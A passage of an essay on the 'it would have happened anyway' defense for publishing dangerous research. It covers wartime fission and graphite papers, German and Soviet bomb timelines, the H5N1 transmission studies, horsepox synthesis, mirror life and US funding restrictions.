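By tracing who read the paper, historians get a fairly clear picture of its effect in Britain and Germany. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experimenting with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. Plokhy adds in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* that German physicists met under the ministry's auspices on 29 April, one week after the paper appeared, to set up what became known as the Uranium Club.

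The timing is good evidence of a connection, but other things were happening in the same weeks. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) reports that Joos and his colleague Wilhelm Hanle proposed a "uranium machine" of their own that April. On 30 April, the New York Times covered a public meeting of physicists and reported that a little uranium could wreck New York.

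It is also unclear how much Germany gained from starting in April. The ministry's project had little support, and the army drafted many of the physicists that spring and summer. Serious work began only in September, when war broke out and the army took over the project. According to Plokhy, the army acted after several German scientists wrote to it. If the French had not published, those letters might have come in July or August instead, and the army might still have taken over in September. The paper may therefore have advanced official German interest by some months and serious work by less, or not at all.

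Weart was less sure about the Soviet Union, where he thought the French paper might have prompted Igor Kurchatov and others to write to the Academy of Sciences. Plokhy traces the Soviet project to a different publication, a front-page New York Times article on uranium research from 5 May 1940. The reporter, William Laurence, was worried about a German bomb. George Vernadsky, a historian at Yale, posted the article to his father Vladimir, an eminent geochemist in the Soviet Union. Vladimir wrote to the Academy and then to the government, and by the end of July there was a commission on uranium.

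Historians rarely have a trail this complete, from a newspaper to a letter to a commission. Yet the commission did not bring a Soviet bomb much closer. Soviet experts rejected a proposal for one in early 1941, and the German invasion that June stopped the work. Letters can show that a publication prompted people to start, but an early start may make very little difference if the work then stops for a year or more.

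### Rules for imagining a different history

Anyone can invent a past in which a paper changed everything or nothing. To limit this, the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six tests in 1996, each of which Virmajoki (2020) examines in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*. Under these tests, a historian should state exactly what is different and which outcome is in question, change as few well-established facts as possible, and spell out the principles that link the change to the outcome. Those principles must be consistent with each other and with the imagined change, fit what is known from theory and statistics, and have implications that someone could check elsewhere.

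For the French paper, a small change is easy to find. Weart thinks Joliot's group might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Niels Bohr or a leading American scientist had written to them about it. Bohr had already drafted a letter asking his own institute in Denmark to hold back, so a historian can imagine a second letter to Paris without changing anyone's character or abilities. Imagining that no physicist in Europe cared about fission would change much more of history, and the historian would learn little about Joliot's choice.

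The requirement of consistency is harder to meet. Virmajoki recounts a dispute over Robert Fogel's claim that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways. Fogel argued in part that Americans would have invented the car engine sooner. Jon Elster objected that any theory of invention that predicts early cars ought to predict railways too. The same problem arises if someone says that German physicists were so capable that they would have counted the neutrons themselves within weeks. That person also has to explain why physicists that capable and interested had not done it by April.

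Historians who imagine a pact that kept the French paper from being published must also remove whatever else the pact would have prevented. That might include the newspaper headline of 30 April, which reported a meeting where Bohr talked about chain reactions. Bohr had agreed to go along with Szilard's plan, so he might well have avoided the subject if Joliot had accepted it too. The headline is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the news would have reached Germany a week later without the French paper.

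In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, Levy (2015) recommends keeping counterfactual predictions fairly short-term and testing them against competing ones. He also warns that people may react in ways that return history to its original course. For example, a government that misses one warning may well get another.

The historian Alex Wellerstein described such a case in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, conducted in 2014 by Katja Grace, a researcher studying Szilard. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, prepared with Szilard, about the danger of a German bomb. According to Physics World and many other accounts, the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein doubts that the date of the bomb would have changed much without it. The letter led to a small advisory committee, and he suspects that another part of the government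 would soon have set up something similar. The turning point came in 1941, when British scientists concluded that a bomb was practical. The committee's chairman did not pass on their report, so a British emissary came over and persuaded influential Americans in person. Wellerstein calls his conclusion speculative, and adds that the committee did interest several scientists who might otherwise have been busy with other war work.

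Hindsight bias distorts all such judgements. People who know how something turned out think it was more likely beforehand than they would have thought at the time. Levy notes that people therefore see more chance in the future than in the past. The bias makes the anyway defense seem stronger, because the atomic bomb seems inevitable now that it exists. In the spring of 1939, Fermi, Bohr and Joliot's group all thought that a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all.

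Hindsight can also make discoverers look worse, because the danger seems more obvious than it was at the time. Szilard's 1934 patent on the chain reaction relied on a nuclear process that nobody had observed, and he expected to find it in the wrong elements. Yet he now seems to have been right from the start, and Joliot seems careless. Wellerstein calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" and complains that popular histories smooth out the mistakes.

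Levy reports that working through alternative histories reduces the bias to some extent. Looking up what people predicted at the time also helps, because nobody can adjust a dated forecast afterwards. In late 1942 Vannevar Bush, who was pressing for a full American programme, expected atomic bomb production to begin around the end of 1944 or the start of 1945. The first bomb was ready in July 1945, at five times the cost he expected.

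### The carbon measurement

Szilard had more success keeping a second result secret. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, a rare form of water that was very hard to get. In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, persuaded him to withhold it.

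In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement in Heidelberg and got a much higher figure. The Germans gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, of which they never had enough. Weart concluded in 1976 that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park and colleagues recalculated the results from the wartime reports. The table gives the figures for pure carbon in millibarns, which measure how likely a nucleus is to absorb a passing neutron. Karl-Heinz Höcker, a physicist in the German project, had calculated that a reactor could not work if this figure was above 7.8.

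| Source of the figure | Absorption by pure carbon (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Werner Heisenberg's prediction, 1939–40 | 3.0 |
| Anderson and Fermi, April 1940 (withheld) | 3.0 |
| Bothe and Jensen, January 1941 | 7.5, give or take 1 |
| American repeat, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern calculation | 3.2 |

Bothe's figure is the furthest from the modern one, but he had worse graphite. It contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly, though a colleague had tested another sample and found no boron. Fermi's figure was close to the truth partly by luck, because his graphite was also impure and errors in his method hid the effect of the impurities. Both sides also used the same inaccurate value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which threw their absorption figures off by about 20 percent.

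If the American figure had appeared in print in the spring of 1940, Bothe would have seen that it matched Heisenberg's prediction and not his own result, and he would probably have suspected an impurity. But Hanle pointed out the boron impurity anyway in April 1941, only three months after Bothe's experiment. The German army knew about the boron when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but it still rejected graphite because it thought making a purer kind was practically impossible.

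The Americans also nearly gave up on graphite. They succeeded because they found an unusually pure raw material from a Pennsylvania oil company and the government gave their order priority over all others. Germany stopped receiving American petroleum coke, the raw material for the best graphite, in January 1940, and its steelworks were severely short of coke of any kind. Park and colleagues conclude that a graphite reactor was not feasible for Germany in 1942, regardless of what its physicists knew.

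For Germany, this answers most of Weart's argument. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, go a little too far when they cite the new analysis as showing that Bothe's measurement was "absolutely correct". The measurement was roughly right for German graphite, but his figure for carbon itself was more than twice the true one. They also say that the army chose heavy water in May 1940 because of Bothe's measurement, which he did not make until January 1941.

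Weart also considered other countries. Soviet physicists did not take carbon seriously at first, and the British followed the French in preferring heavy water. Publication might have changed their plans, although the German invasion would still have interrupted Soviet work in 1941. Nobody at Columbia could have known in 1940 that a shortage of coke would protect them from a German graphite reactor, so withholding the figure was still a sensible precaution.

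### Could Germany have built a bomb in time?

If Germany could not have built a bomb during the war, no single publication could have enabled it to. To test whether Germany could have built one, Popp and colleagues drew up a budget using the records of two real projects, the American Manhattan Project and Germany's V-2 rocket programme.

Popp and colleagues reasoned that to change the outcome of the war, Germany would have needed several bombs by the Allied landings of June 1944, or by the end of that year at the latest. The Americans took about three years to make their first four bombs after formally setting up the Manhattan Project in August 1942, and roughly three years of research had come before that. A well-organised programme might have shortened the research, but Popp and colleagues think Germany would still have had to start in earnest by about the middle of 1940.

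Bombs could use either enriched uranium or plutonium, an element that reactors make from uranium. Enriching uranium took about two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's money and labour. By the end of the war, the enrichment plants were using close to 1 percent of American electricity, equal to about 3 percent of Germany's. Popp and colleagues rule out this route for Germany, partly because such large plants would have been easy to bomb.

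Plutonium was a cheaper route to a bomb than enriched uranium, and Germany might have found the money for it, since the V-2 programme cost two billion marks, roughly twice as much as the American plutonium works. But Germany spent only about one two-hundredth of that sum on its nuclear project. It also produced only about 14 tonnes of uranium metal during the entire war, while a single American pilot reactor held about 100. Historians who compared these figures concluded that a few German plutonium bombs were very unlikely, though not quite impossible.

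The budget of one successful project can overstate what was necessary. The Americans were in a hurry and pursued several methods at once. Ord points out that soon after the war, small teams used existing engineering techniques to get a far more efficient enrichment method working. Germany had worked on the same method, but it was still experimental when the war ended. The budget is therefore probably about right for the war itself, but it would be a poor guide for a longer period because cheaper methods had time to mature.

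Popp and colleagues also argue that the German bomb programme never started, so it can't be said to have failed. German physicists worked on reactors, and none of them properly calculated how a bomb would work. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had made that calculation in a few days in early 1940. They secretly sent the government a memorandum, which led to the report that later persuaded the Americans. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the German project, agrees that Germany never made the industrial effort a bomb would have needed, but believes that its scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues reject the second point, because the scientists neglected bomb physics even though it needed little more than paper.

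Their account suggests that keeping the Frisch–Peierls memorandum secret mattered far more than keeping the carbon figure secret. Publishing the memorandum in a journal in the spring of 1940 would have given the German army the calculation it lacked, at almost the last moment when starting a bomb program could have mattered. The calculation alone would still not have been enough, because Germany was about to defeat France and saw no need for a new weapon, and it would have had to build most of the plutonium industry under air attack.

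### A paper that two countries barely used

Historians can compare countries to see what happened when a useful clue was published. In late May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to withhold the paper. But on 15 June the Physical Review printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of the same process without seeing its connection with bombs.

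German physicists read McMillan and Abelson's letter. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had already thought of using a new element made from uranium, and he learned from their results that he had picked the wrong one. According to Popp and colleagues, anyone who knew the published theory of fission could then have worked out that plutonium might serve in a bomb. So withholding Turner's paper probably kept the idea from Germany for only a few weeks. But the Germans did almost nothing with it. In its report of February 1942, the army praised the new element in the introduction and conclusion but cited no experiments on it. Germany had no working cyclotron, the machine then needed to make even a tiny sample, and the project did not control the two in occupied Paris and Copenhagen.

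The Soviet Union needed the same clue, but Ord reports that its physicists noticed the letter only three years later, after spies had drawn their attention to plutonium. The letter seems to have done little to speed up either country's work, though it looks very dangerous in retrospect.

The letter may have had more effect on American secrecy. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and Weart thinks this helped settle the argument over censorship. But around the beginning of June, before the letter appeared, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had talked at length with Szilard, had found a way to organise censorship. He proposed that a committee screen papers on fission before journals printed them, and within weeks it controlled everything American physicists published on the subject. Breit would probably have made the same proposal without the letter, though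 other physicists might have taken longer to accept it.

Grace assessed Szilard's whole campaign in a 2015 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to MIRI's *New report*, his efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways things could have gone, but may have made little difference in the end because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Both judgements seem right. In 1940 Szilard had to allow for a Germany with good graphite and an interested army, so his precautions could have been worth taking even if they turned out to be unnecessary.

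### What silence gave away

Withholding papers can alert a rival to secret work, an effect that a simple comparison of published and withheld papers leaves out. In June 1940 two of Kurchatov's colleagues reported in the Physical Review that uranium occasionally splits by itself. American laboratories would ordinarily have replied to such a finding, but none did. Herbert York, an American physicist who later directed a weapons laboratory, wrote that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the United States had a large secret project. Soviet physicists also noticed that well-known American names no longer appeared in the journals.

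In August 1945 the United States released the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb. Censors had meant to leave out a sentence about a reactor problem, but it appeared in the first version and they removed it from the second. According to Ord, Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence, noticed the omission and realised that the problem was important. Removing the sentence might have revealed more than leaving it in would have.

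German journals continued to publish during the war, printing some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, many by leading members of the uranium project. Peierls read them in Britain and correctly concluded that Germany had no crash programme, but it was hard to be sure. When the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer saw a revealing German paper in 1944, he warned that it might be a deliberate deception.

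### How much time did Soviet spies save?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, after its spies had sent home thousands of pages from the British and American projects. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judged that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without the spying, two or three years later than it did. The historian Richard Rhodes puts the difference at two years. Ord gives one to two years as the usual range.

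The first official American forecast provides a rough check. Dated 31 October 1946 and quoted in a CIA history, it said the Soviet Union would probably be able to produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. If an observer would have expected the same without much Soviet spying, the Soviets were one to four years early. But the forecasters had very little evidence, so their agreement with the historians may be partly luck.

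Rhodes bases his estimate mainly on plutonium. The Soviets learned from spies in March 1943 that reactors could make it and that it could be used in a bomb. Otherwise they would have learned this in August 1945. Spying gave them the knowledge 29 months early, but it would have brought their bomb forward by that much only if they had used all of that time well. In 1943 their project had about 20 scientists. In an article on Holloway's book, the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) says Soviet leaders felt no urgency even when the first American test was imminent. They expanded the project enormously only after the bombing of Hiroshima, which showed everyone that a bomb was possible.

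The Soviets were also short of uranium. Kurchatov, who led the project, said that supplies captured in Germany had brought forward their first plutonium-producing reactor by about a year. If uranium was holding up the reactor, knowing earlier how to build one would have saved less time than it seems. But the most detailed secrets about the bomb itself arrived in 1945, when the project was about to grow and could make much better use of them. A historian therefore has to say what the alternative history leaves out. Leaving out the spies but keeping Hiroshima and the Smyth Report gives an acceleration of perhaps two years, and leaving out all three would give a much larger one.

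The scientists' memories are an unreliable guide because most of them did not know about the spying. Kurchatov could not reveal his sources, so he presented what he had learned as promising ideas in meetings and seminars, and his colleagues then did the research themselves. According to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, when Stalin was deciding whether to resume nuclear work in 1942, the scientists the government consulted heard nothing about the intelligence from Britain. A Soviet physicist could honestly remember making a discovery independently after Kurchatov had suggested where to look. A list of multiple discoveries compiled from such memories would include some that were copies.

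New documents may still change these estimates. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that he wondered, when his book was nearly finished, whether to wait for more Soviet material, and that a great deal has come out since.

### York's alternative histories

Most historians give their counterfactuals a sentence or two, but York wrote his out in full, with dates, in *The Advisors* (1976). His subject was the hydrogen bomb, which can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. In October 1949 a committee of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer advised the American government against a crash programme to build one. President Truman went ahead, and the United States tested a full-scale device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller, partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

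York asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. In what he called the worst plausible alternative, the Soviet Union keeps to its real timetable and the United States begins serious work only after the Soviet test of 1953. York thought the Americans would still have had a hydrogen bomb at about the same time as the Soviets or soon afterwards, and would meanwhile have had a large stock of powerful fission bombs to deter an attack. In the alternative he considered most probable, the Soviets also take longer because they have no American tests to spur them on. Both countries then get the weapon some years later than they did, with more time to negotiate a ban.

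The two histories differ mainly in how strongly the Soviet Union was reacting to the United States, which York could not observe. By writing out both, he showed that this assumption greatly changes the estimated acceleration but hardly affects his conclusion that waiting would have been safe. Someone who believed that the Soviets would have developed the weapon anyway could accept the worst plausible alternative and still think that Truman should have waited.

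York had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb and had been the first director of the Livermore laboratory, founded in 1952 to speed up such work, so he had good reason to prefer a history in which the rush was necessary. Levy warns of "counterfactuals of convenience", which people construct to support what they already want to believe, but York's counterfactual contradicted the history he had reason to prefer. But York wrote long before the Soviet archives opened, and had to infer much of the Soviet timetable from the tests that American instruments had detected.

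## Did pathogen research bring its own dangers forward?

Historians of the atomic bomb know when each country got one, so they only have to estimate when it would have got one otherwise. For dangerous findings about viruses, there is usually no date of harm to compare against because, as far as anyone knows, nobody has yet used them to do harm. One can still ask whether somebody else was about to make the same finding, and who it enabled to do something they could not do before. Virologists and their critics publicly debated both questions over bird flu in 2011 and 2012, and over a synthetic relative of smallpox in 2018. Since December 2024, biologists have been trying to answer them in advance for "mirror life", which nobody has made.

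### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a strain of influenza that devastates bird populations and occasionally infects people. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites World Health Organization (WHO) figures of 454 deaths among 860 confirmed human cases since 2003. The 1918 influenza killed at least 50 million people, though only about 2.5 percent of those who caught it died. H5N1's true death rate may be much lower than the confirmed cases suggest, because people with mild infections rarely get tested. The virologist Peter Palese raised this objection at the time, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. People were not catching the virus from one another, but public health officials feared that it would mutate to spread between them.

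In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his group had made a form of H5N1 that could spread between mammals through the air. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that he described it as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had reached the same general conclusion through a different kind of experiment. Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*, so each could say that the other would have published anyway.

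The anyway defense is very strong for either paper alone, but the two groups shared a goal and a funder. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, both wanted to know which genetic changes would show that a wild virus was becoming able to spread between mammals, so that health officials could watch for them. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* notes that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies. When critics attacked the work, its most prominent defenders included its funders. Fauci, Nabel and Collins, who wrote *Dangerous flu virus research a risk worth taking*, headed an NIH institute, its vaccine centre and the NIH as a whole.

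NIH funding was therefore a shared cause of the two papers. If Fouchier had chosen another subject, the world would have learned nearly the same thing from Kawaoka at about the same time. But if the NIH had refused to fund any experiment of this kind, both papers might have been delayed for years. Another funder might eventually have stepped in, since H5N1 worried governments worldwide, but we can't infer much about how soon from two projects with the same funder. So the NIH has a much weaker case than either scientist for saying that the research would have happened anyway.

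The publication dates don't help much either. *Enough about mutant bird flu* (Yong, 2012) reports that the first paper came out in May 2012 and the second on 22 June, but the same official review had delayed both.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government on research that others could misuse, conducted that review. It had no power to stop publication. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details someone would need to repeat the experiments, mainly because it judged that the risk of misuse outweighed the benefits to science and public health. It reversed itself the following March after considering revised versions, voting unanimously in favor of publishing one in full and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the other (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using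 Pathogens*).

The split vote suggests that some members saw an important difference between the two papers. If they were right, the less worrying paper would not have done all the harm that the more worrying one could, so its existence only partly excuses the other.

By March there was also less to protect, because Fouchier's announcement and months of headlines had already revealed that the result was possible. Leaving out the details could only have kept the method secret. Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts at secrecy can be counterproductive, because a public row draws attention to the information and shows would-be attackers which approaches experts fear most.

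### Would nature have done it first?

Defenders of the H5N1 work also argued that the danger could come from wild viruses, which no advisory board could control. Kawaoka (2012), in *Flu transmission work is urgent*, argued that since the mutations "may emerge in nature", it would be irresponsible not to study them. Wild bird flu viruses already carried each of the changes in Fouchier's virus, although no single strain had them all. According to press coverage quoted by the blog emptywheel, most of the 22 experts at a WHO meeting in Geneva in February 2012 thought that the "real and present danger" from wild viruses far outweighed a theoretical risk of terrorism.

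Some people accepted that nature might produce such a virus and still opposed full publication. Michael Osterholm, a member of the NSABB, said on The Diane Rehm Show's *Biomedical Experiments and Public Safety* (2011) that the new data supported the possibility of a natural pandemic strain. But he did not want to give the details to people who might use them to do harm, or to well-meaning people who might have an accident. In *The ultimate biological threat* (2012), D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign that eradicated smallpox, also argued against publication. He thought that an H5N1 virus able to spread like pandemic flu would be a worse weapon than any in science fiction.

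The defense that a danger would have arisen anyway is weaker when the other possible source is nature rather than a rival laboratory, for two reasons. First, nature might take much longer. Kawaoka said only that the mutations may emerge, and if the chance were 1 percent a year, the average wait would be a century. Second, a natural pandemic would not replace the danger from the laboratory. When a rival publishes the same paper, the world ends up with one dangerous method, whoever comes first. But a virus could evolve in a poultry market in one decade, and another could escape from a laboratory freezer in the next.

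The argument from nature is better as an argument about benefits. If a virus like Fouchier's could appear in birds, knowing what to look for might help officials catch it early. Lewis and colleagues describe the choice of how much to publish as a dilemma in which nature is one of the "bad actors": publishing more helps people who would misuse the findings, but publishing less makes a natural outbreak harder to monitor. Experts disagreed about how useful the findings would be for monitoring, and the NSABB had at first thought the benefits too small.

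The American government nevertheless wrote the argument into its rules. From February 2013 the health department would fund certain H5N1 experiments only if natural evolution could produce the same virus. Gerald Epstein, who reviewed these policies for RAND, calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important of the conditions. He reasons that if a virus would never arise outside the laboratory, studying it creates a risk and protects nobody, because only the research could cause an outbreak.

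The 2013 test makes sense as a minimum requirement, but it sets no time limit, so a virus that might evolve naturally once in ten thousand years would pass. The 2017 version was somewhat stricter because it required a "credible source of a potential future human pandemic". The 2024 version dropped the principle, which Epstein found hard to explain. He worried that researchers could now argue that basic knowledge might someday prove valuable enough to justify almost any risk.

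### Horsepox

Vaccination eradicated smallpox, and the only known stocks of the virus are held securely in Russia and the United States. In January 2018 researchers at the University of Alberta published a paper describing how they had built horsepox, a related virus that does not make people ill, from synthetic DNA. A New York company, Tonix Pharmaceuticals, had paid for the work as a step towards a new smallpox vaccine. But Noyce and Evans, who had done the experiments, acknowledged in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018) that any method that could assemble horsepox could also be used for smallpox.

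Ryan Noyce and David Evans defended their work by arguing that securing the known stocks had long since stopped being enough. Other scientists had already rebuilt poliovirus, they said, which showed that synthetic biology could produce any virus without access to stored samples. Volker Thiel, the academic editor of their paper, agreed that people were right to ask about smallpox. But Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, concluded that their paper brought "no major change" in the likelihood of smallpox returning.

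The critics thought it did change something. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that publication lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox and that the claimed benefits did not justify this. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, pointed out that nobody had synthesised a virus from this family before, and that Tonix had provided only modest funding. If a government had assumed that such a project would need a large institute and a huge budget, it would have learned otherwise from the synthesis paper.

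Both sides have a point, because knowing that something should be possible is different from knowing that a small team has done it cheaply. Suppose a group will spend three years on a project only if it thinks the chance of success is at least one in two. A demonstration that raises its estimate from 30 percent to 80 percent would lead it to start the project at once, even if it learned no new technique. Noyce and Evans called horsepox the largest virus anyone had assembled so far, which suggests that the synthesis of poliovirus had not settled whether a virus that large could be made.

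People who say that research changed little because everybody already knew the result also give up much of the credit for it, as in the dispute over RLHF. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had altered mousepox, a virus of mice, in a way that let it kill vaccinated animals. According to Lewis and colleagues, another group at the same institution thought the result was predictable and concluded that nobody should have attempted the work. If the horsepox work also changed little, its benefits had to come from the vaccine. Gregory Koblentz thought the scientific case for that vaccine was weak and the business case weaker still.

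His criticism also bears on how soon someone else would have synthesised horsepox if the Alberta group hadn't. If few companies would have thought the project worth paying for, there is less reason to expect that another would soon have done it. But synthesising DNA has been getting cheaper, so fewer and fewer people would have needed a company's backing. Nobody can know when a second group would have made the virus, but an acceleration of several years seems more likely to me than one of several decades.

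Lewis and colleagues would count information as a high risk only if it adds significantly to the harm people could do with what is already widely available. When an attack needs several pieces of knowledge, they consider the piece that is hardest to find the most hazardous, and it may be a practical skill rather than an experimental result. They also ask who the likely attackers are. Publishing an easily found fact does little harm if the attackers are few and very capable, because they probably already know it or could find it themselves. It can be dangerous if there are many unskilled attackers, because a lot of them would never have found it alone.

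By this reasoning, Thiel could be right about a government with a good virology institute, and Tom Inglesby could be right about a less skilled group. Counterfactual possession, meaning whether a particular attacker would have obtained the knowledge without the paper, depends far more on the attacker than on the virus. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* (DiEuliis and Gronvall, 2018) treated the horsepox dispute as an example of how hard it is to forecast either risks or benefits.

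Secrecy also has drawbacks. In 2013, researchers withheld the genetic sequence of what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that no antitoxin could neutralize. When other laboratories eventually examined the bacteria that produced it, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. If the researchers had shared more at the start, somebody would probably have corrected the mistake sooner.

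### An organism that nobody can build yet

Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, mirror images of each other like a pair of gloves. Living things use mostly one form of each. A mirror organism would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that such organisms, above all mirror bacteria, could threaten life broadly, partly because immune systems might not recognise them. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" with its title. As of July 2026, mirror life was still hypothetical.

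*How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that many scientists expect someone will eventually be able to make mirror life. This supports only the weakest form of the anyway defense, that the discovery is bound to happen at some point. Nobody can say that a rival will publish next month. With so much time left, governments can pass laws, funders can refuse grants and the few capable laboratories can talk to each other, all of which may change whether anyone makes mirror life at all.

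The number of groups that could do the work also matters a great deal. Suppose that, once the technology exists, each capable group has a 2 percent chance per year of building a mirror organism, and that a warning or a rule cuts this to 1 percent.

| Capable groups | Average wait at 2 percent each | Average wait at 1 percent each | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 years | 34 years | 17 years |
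| 50 | 1.6 years | 2.5 years | 11 months |

The same amount of restraint gains 17 years when three groups are capable, and less than one year when fifty are. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever each group decides for itself. Here too the defense can be self-fulfilling, if it encourages everyone to put off restraint until fifty laboratories are capable instead of three.

The bird flu researchers had already shown that a small field can restrain itself. In January 2012 only 39 researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, had to sign an agreement to suspend experiments that would make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They had planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. It only delayed the work, and the researchers ended it themselves.

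The defense is harder to dismiss for the intermediate steps. Researchers make individual mirror molecules because they may lead to better medicines, and each new molecule or technique is a small part of what a mirror organism would need. Whoever makes the next one can plausibly say that several other chemists would have made it within a year. But as with Hinton's hundred researchers, this may be true of each step without being true of all of them together. Lewis and colleagues' advice about missing pieces suggests worrying less about the early steps, while most of the others are still unknown, and more about the last and hardest ones. This is one reason it is hard to decide where a ban should begin.

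The warning may itself have brought the danger closer by making mirror life famous. Lewis and colleagues give two precedents. Japan took the international ban on biological weapons in the 1920s as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons were useful, and went on to develop and use them. American worries about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own programme. In October 2026 CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* described mirror biology as a field in its infancy that a great many people were already talking about.

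I think the warning about mirror organisms was still worth giving. People who might one day have built one without realising the danger could act on the warning immediately, whereas a terrorist who read it in 2024 could do nothing with the idea. Nobody had made a mirror organism, so the warning did not prove that one could be made. The attention has also started to produce protection. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November that there may now be a way to detect such organisms. The harm may come later, since people will still remember the idea when the technology is cheap.

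By late 2026 the United States had stopped federal funding for creating mirror organisms. But no government had banned them by law, and scientists disagreed about whether a ban was the right step, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the American rules.

### Do limits on funding stop the work or move it?

If a government refuses to fund an experiment and a laboratory abroad does it instead, the defense that it would have happened anyway was right, and the refusal achieved little. The United States has twice tried limiting funding in this way. In October 2014, after accidents involving anthrax and H5N1 at leading federal laboratories, it paused funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air among mammals. The health department lifted its part of the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with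 a special review.

The American pause reached beyond the United States, because American money pays for research in other countries. *Influenza A viruses are transmitted via the air*, a study from Fouchier's medical centre in Rotterdam, reports that its experiments with the airborne H5N1 virus followed the conditions of the pause.

Two of the projects that the pause had frozen went to the new review in 2018, and the department approved both with changes meant to lower the risks and increase the benefits. The pause delayed those two by more than three years and probably made the work safer. A third proposal, from 2019, received money only for its less dangerous parts, and the department rejected a fourth in 2024.

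Those four were the only proposals reviewed in seven years. Yet when researchers surveyed biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 who answered said their institutions did work that might create viruses of this kind. Epstein thinks either the respondents misunderstood the definition or the review was missing most of the research. If the review was missing it, much of the work continued in the same places under another description, rather than stopping or moving abroad.

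The definition also caused trouble over American-funded research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The NIH judged that the project fell outside the pause, but told the institute to stop and report back if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. The NIH knew where the work was being done and was paying for it, so this was not research that had moved abroad to avoid the rules. The NIH has said that the project could not have produced the virus that causes COVID-19, whose origin was still unsettled when Epstein wrote in 2025.

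The second attempt began in May 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives pathogens harmful new properties. This halted 40 projects, according to the report on 虎嗅网, about half of them on tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease. A permanent policy from the United States Government (2026) followed on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for seven kinds of result if they could seriously harm society, including making a pathogen spread more easily and bringing back an extinct one. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research.

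The policy makes it harder to move the work abroad with American money. It bars federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern" and requires foreign laboratories elsewhere to meet American safety standards. But it can't stop another government or a private company from paying. The horsepox project would have escaped the ban, because a company paid for it and a Canadian university did the work. Extending the rules to private money would take further legal action, which a group of officials is to explore. The policy also exempts purely computational research unless it involves one of the countries or organisations of concern, so federally funded scientists may still design pathogens they aren't allowed to make.

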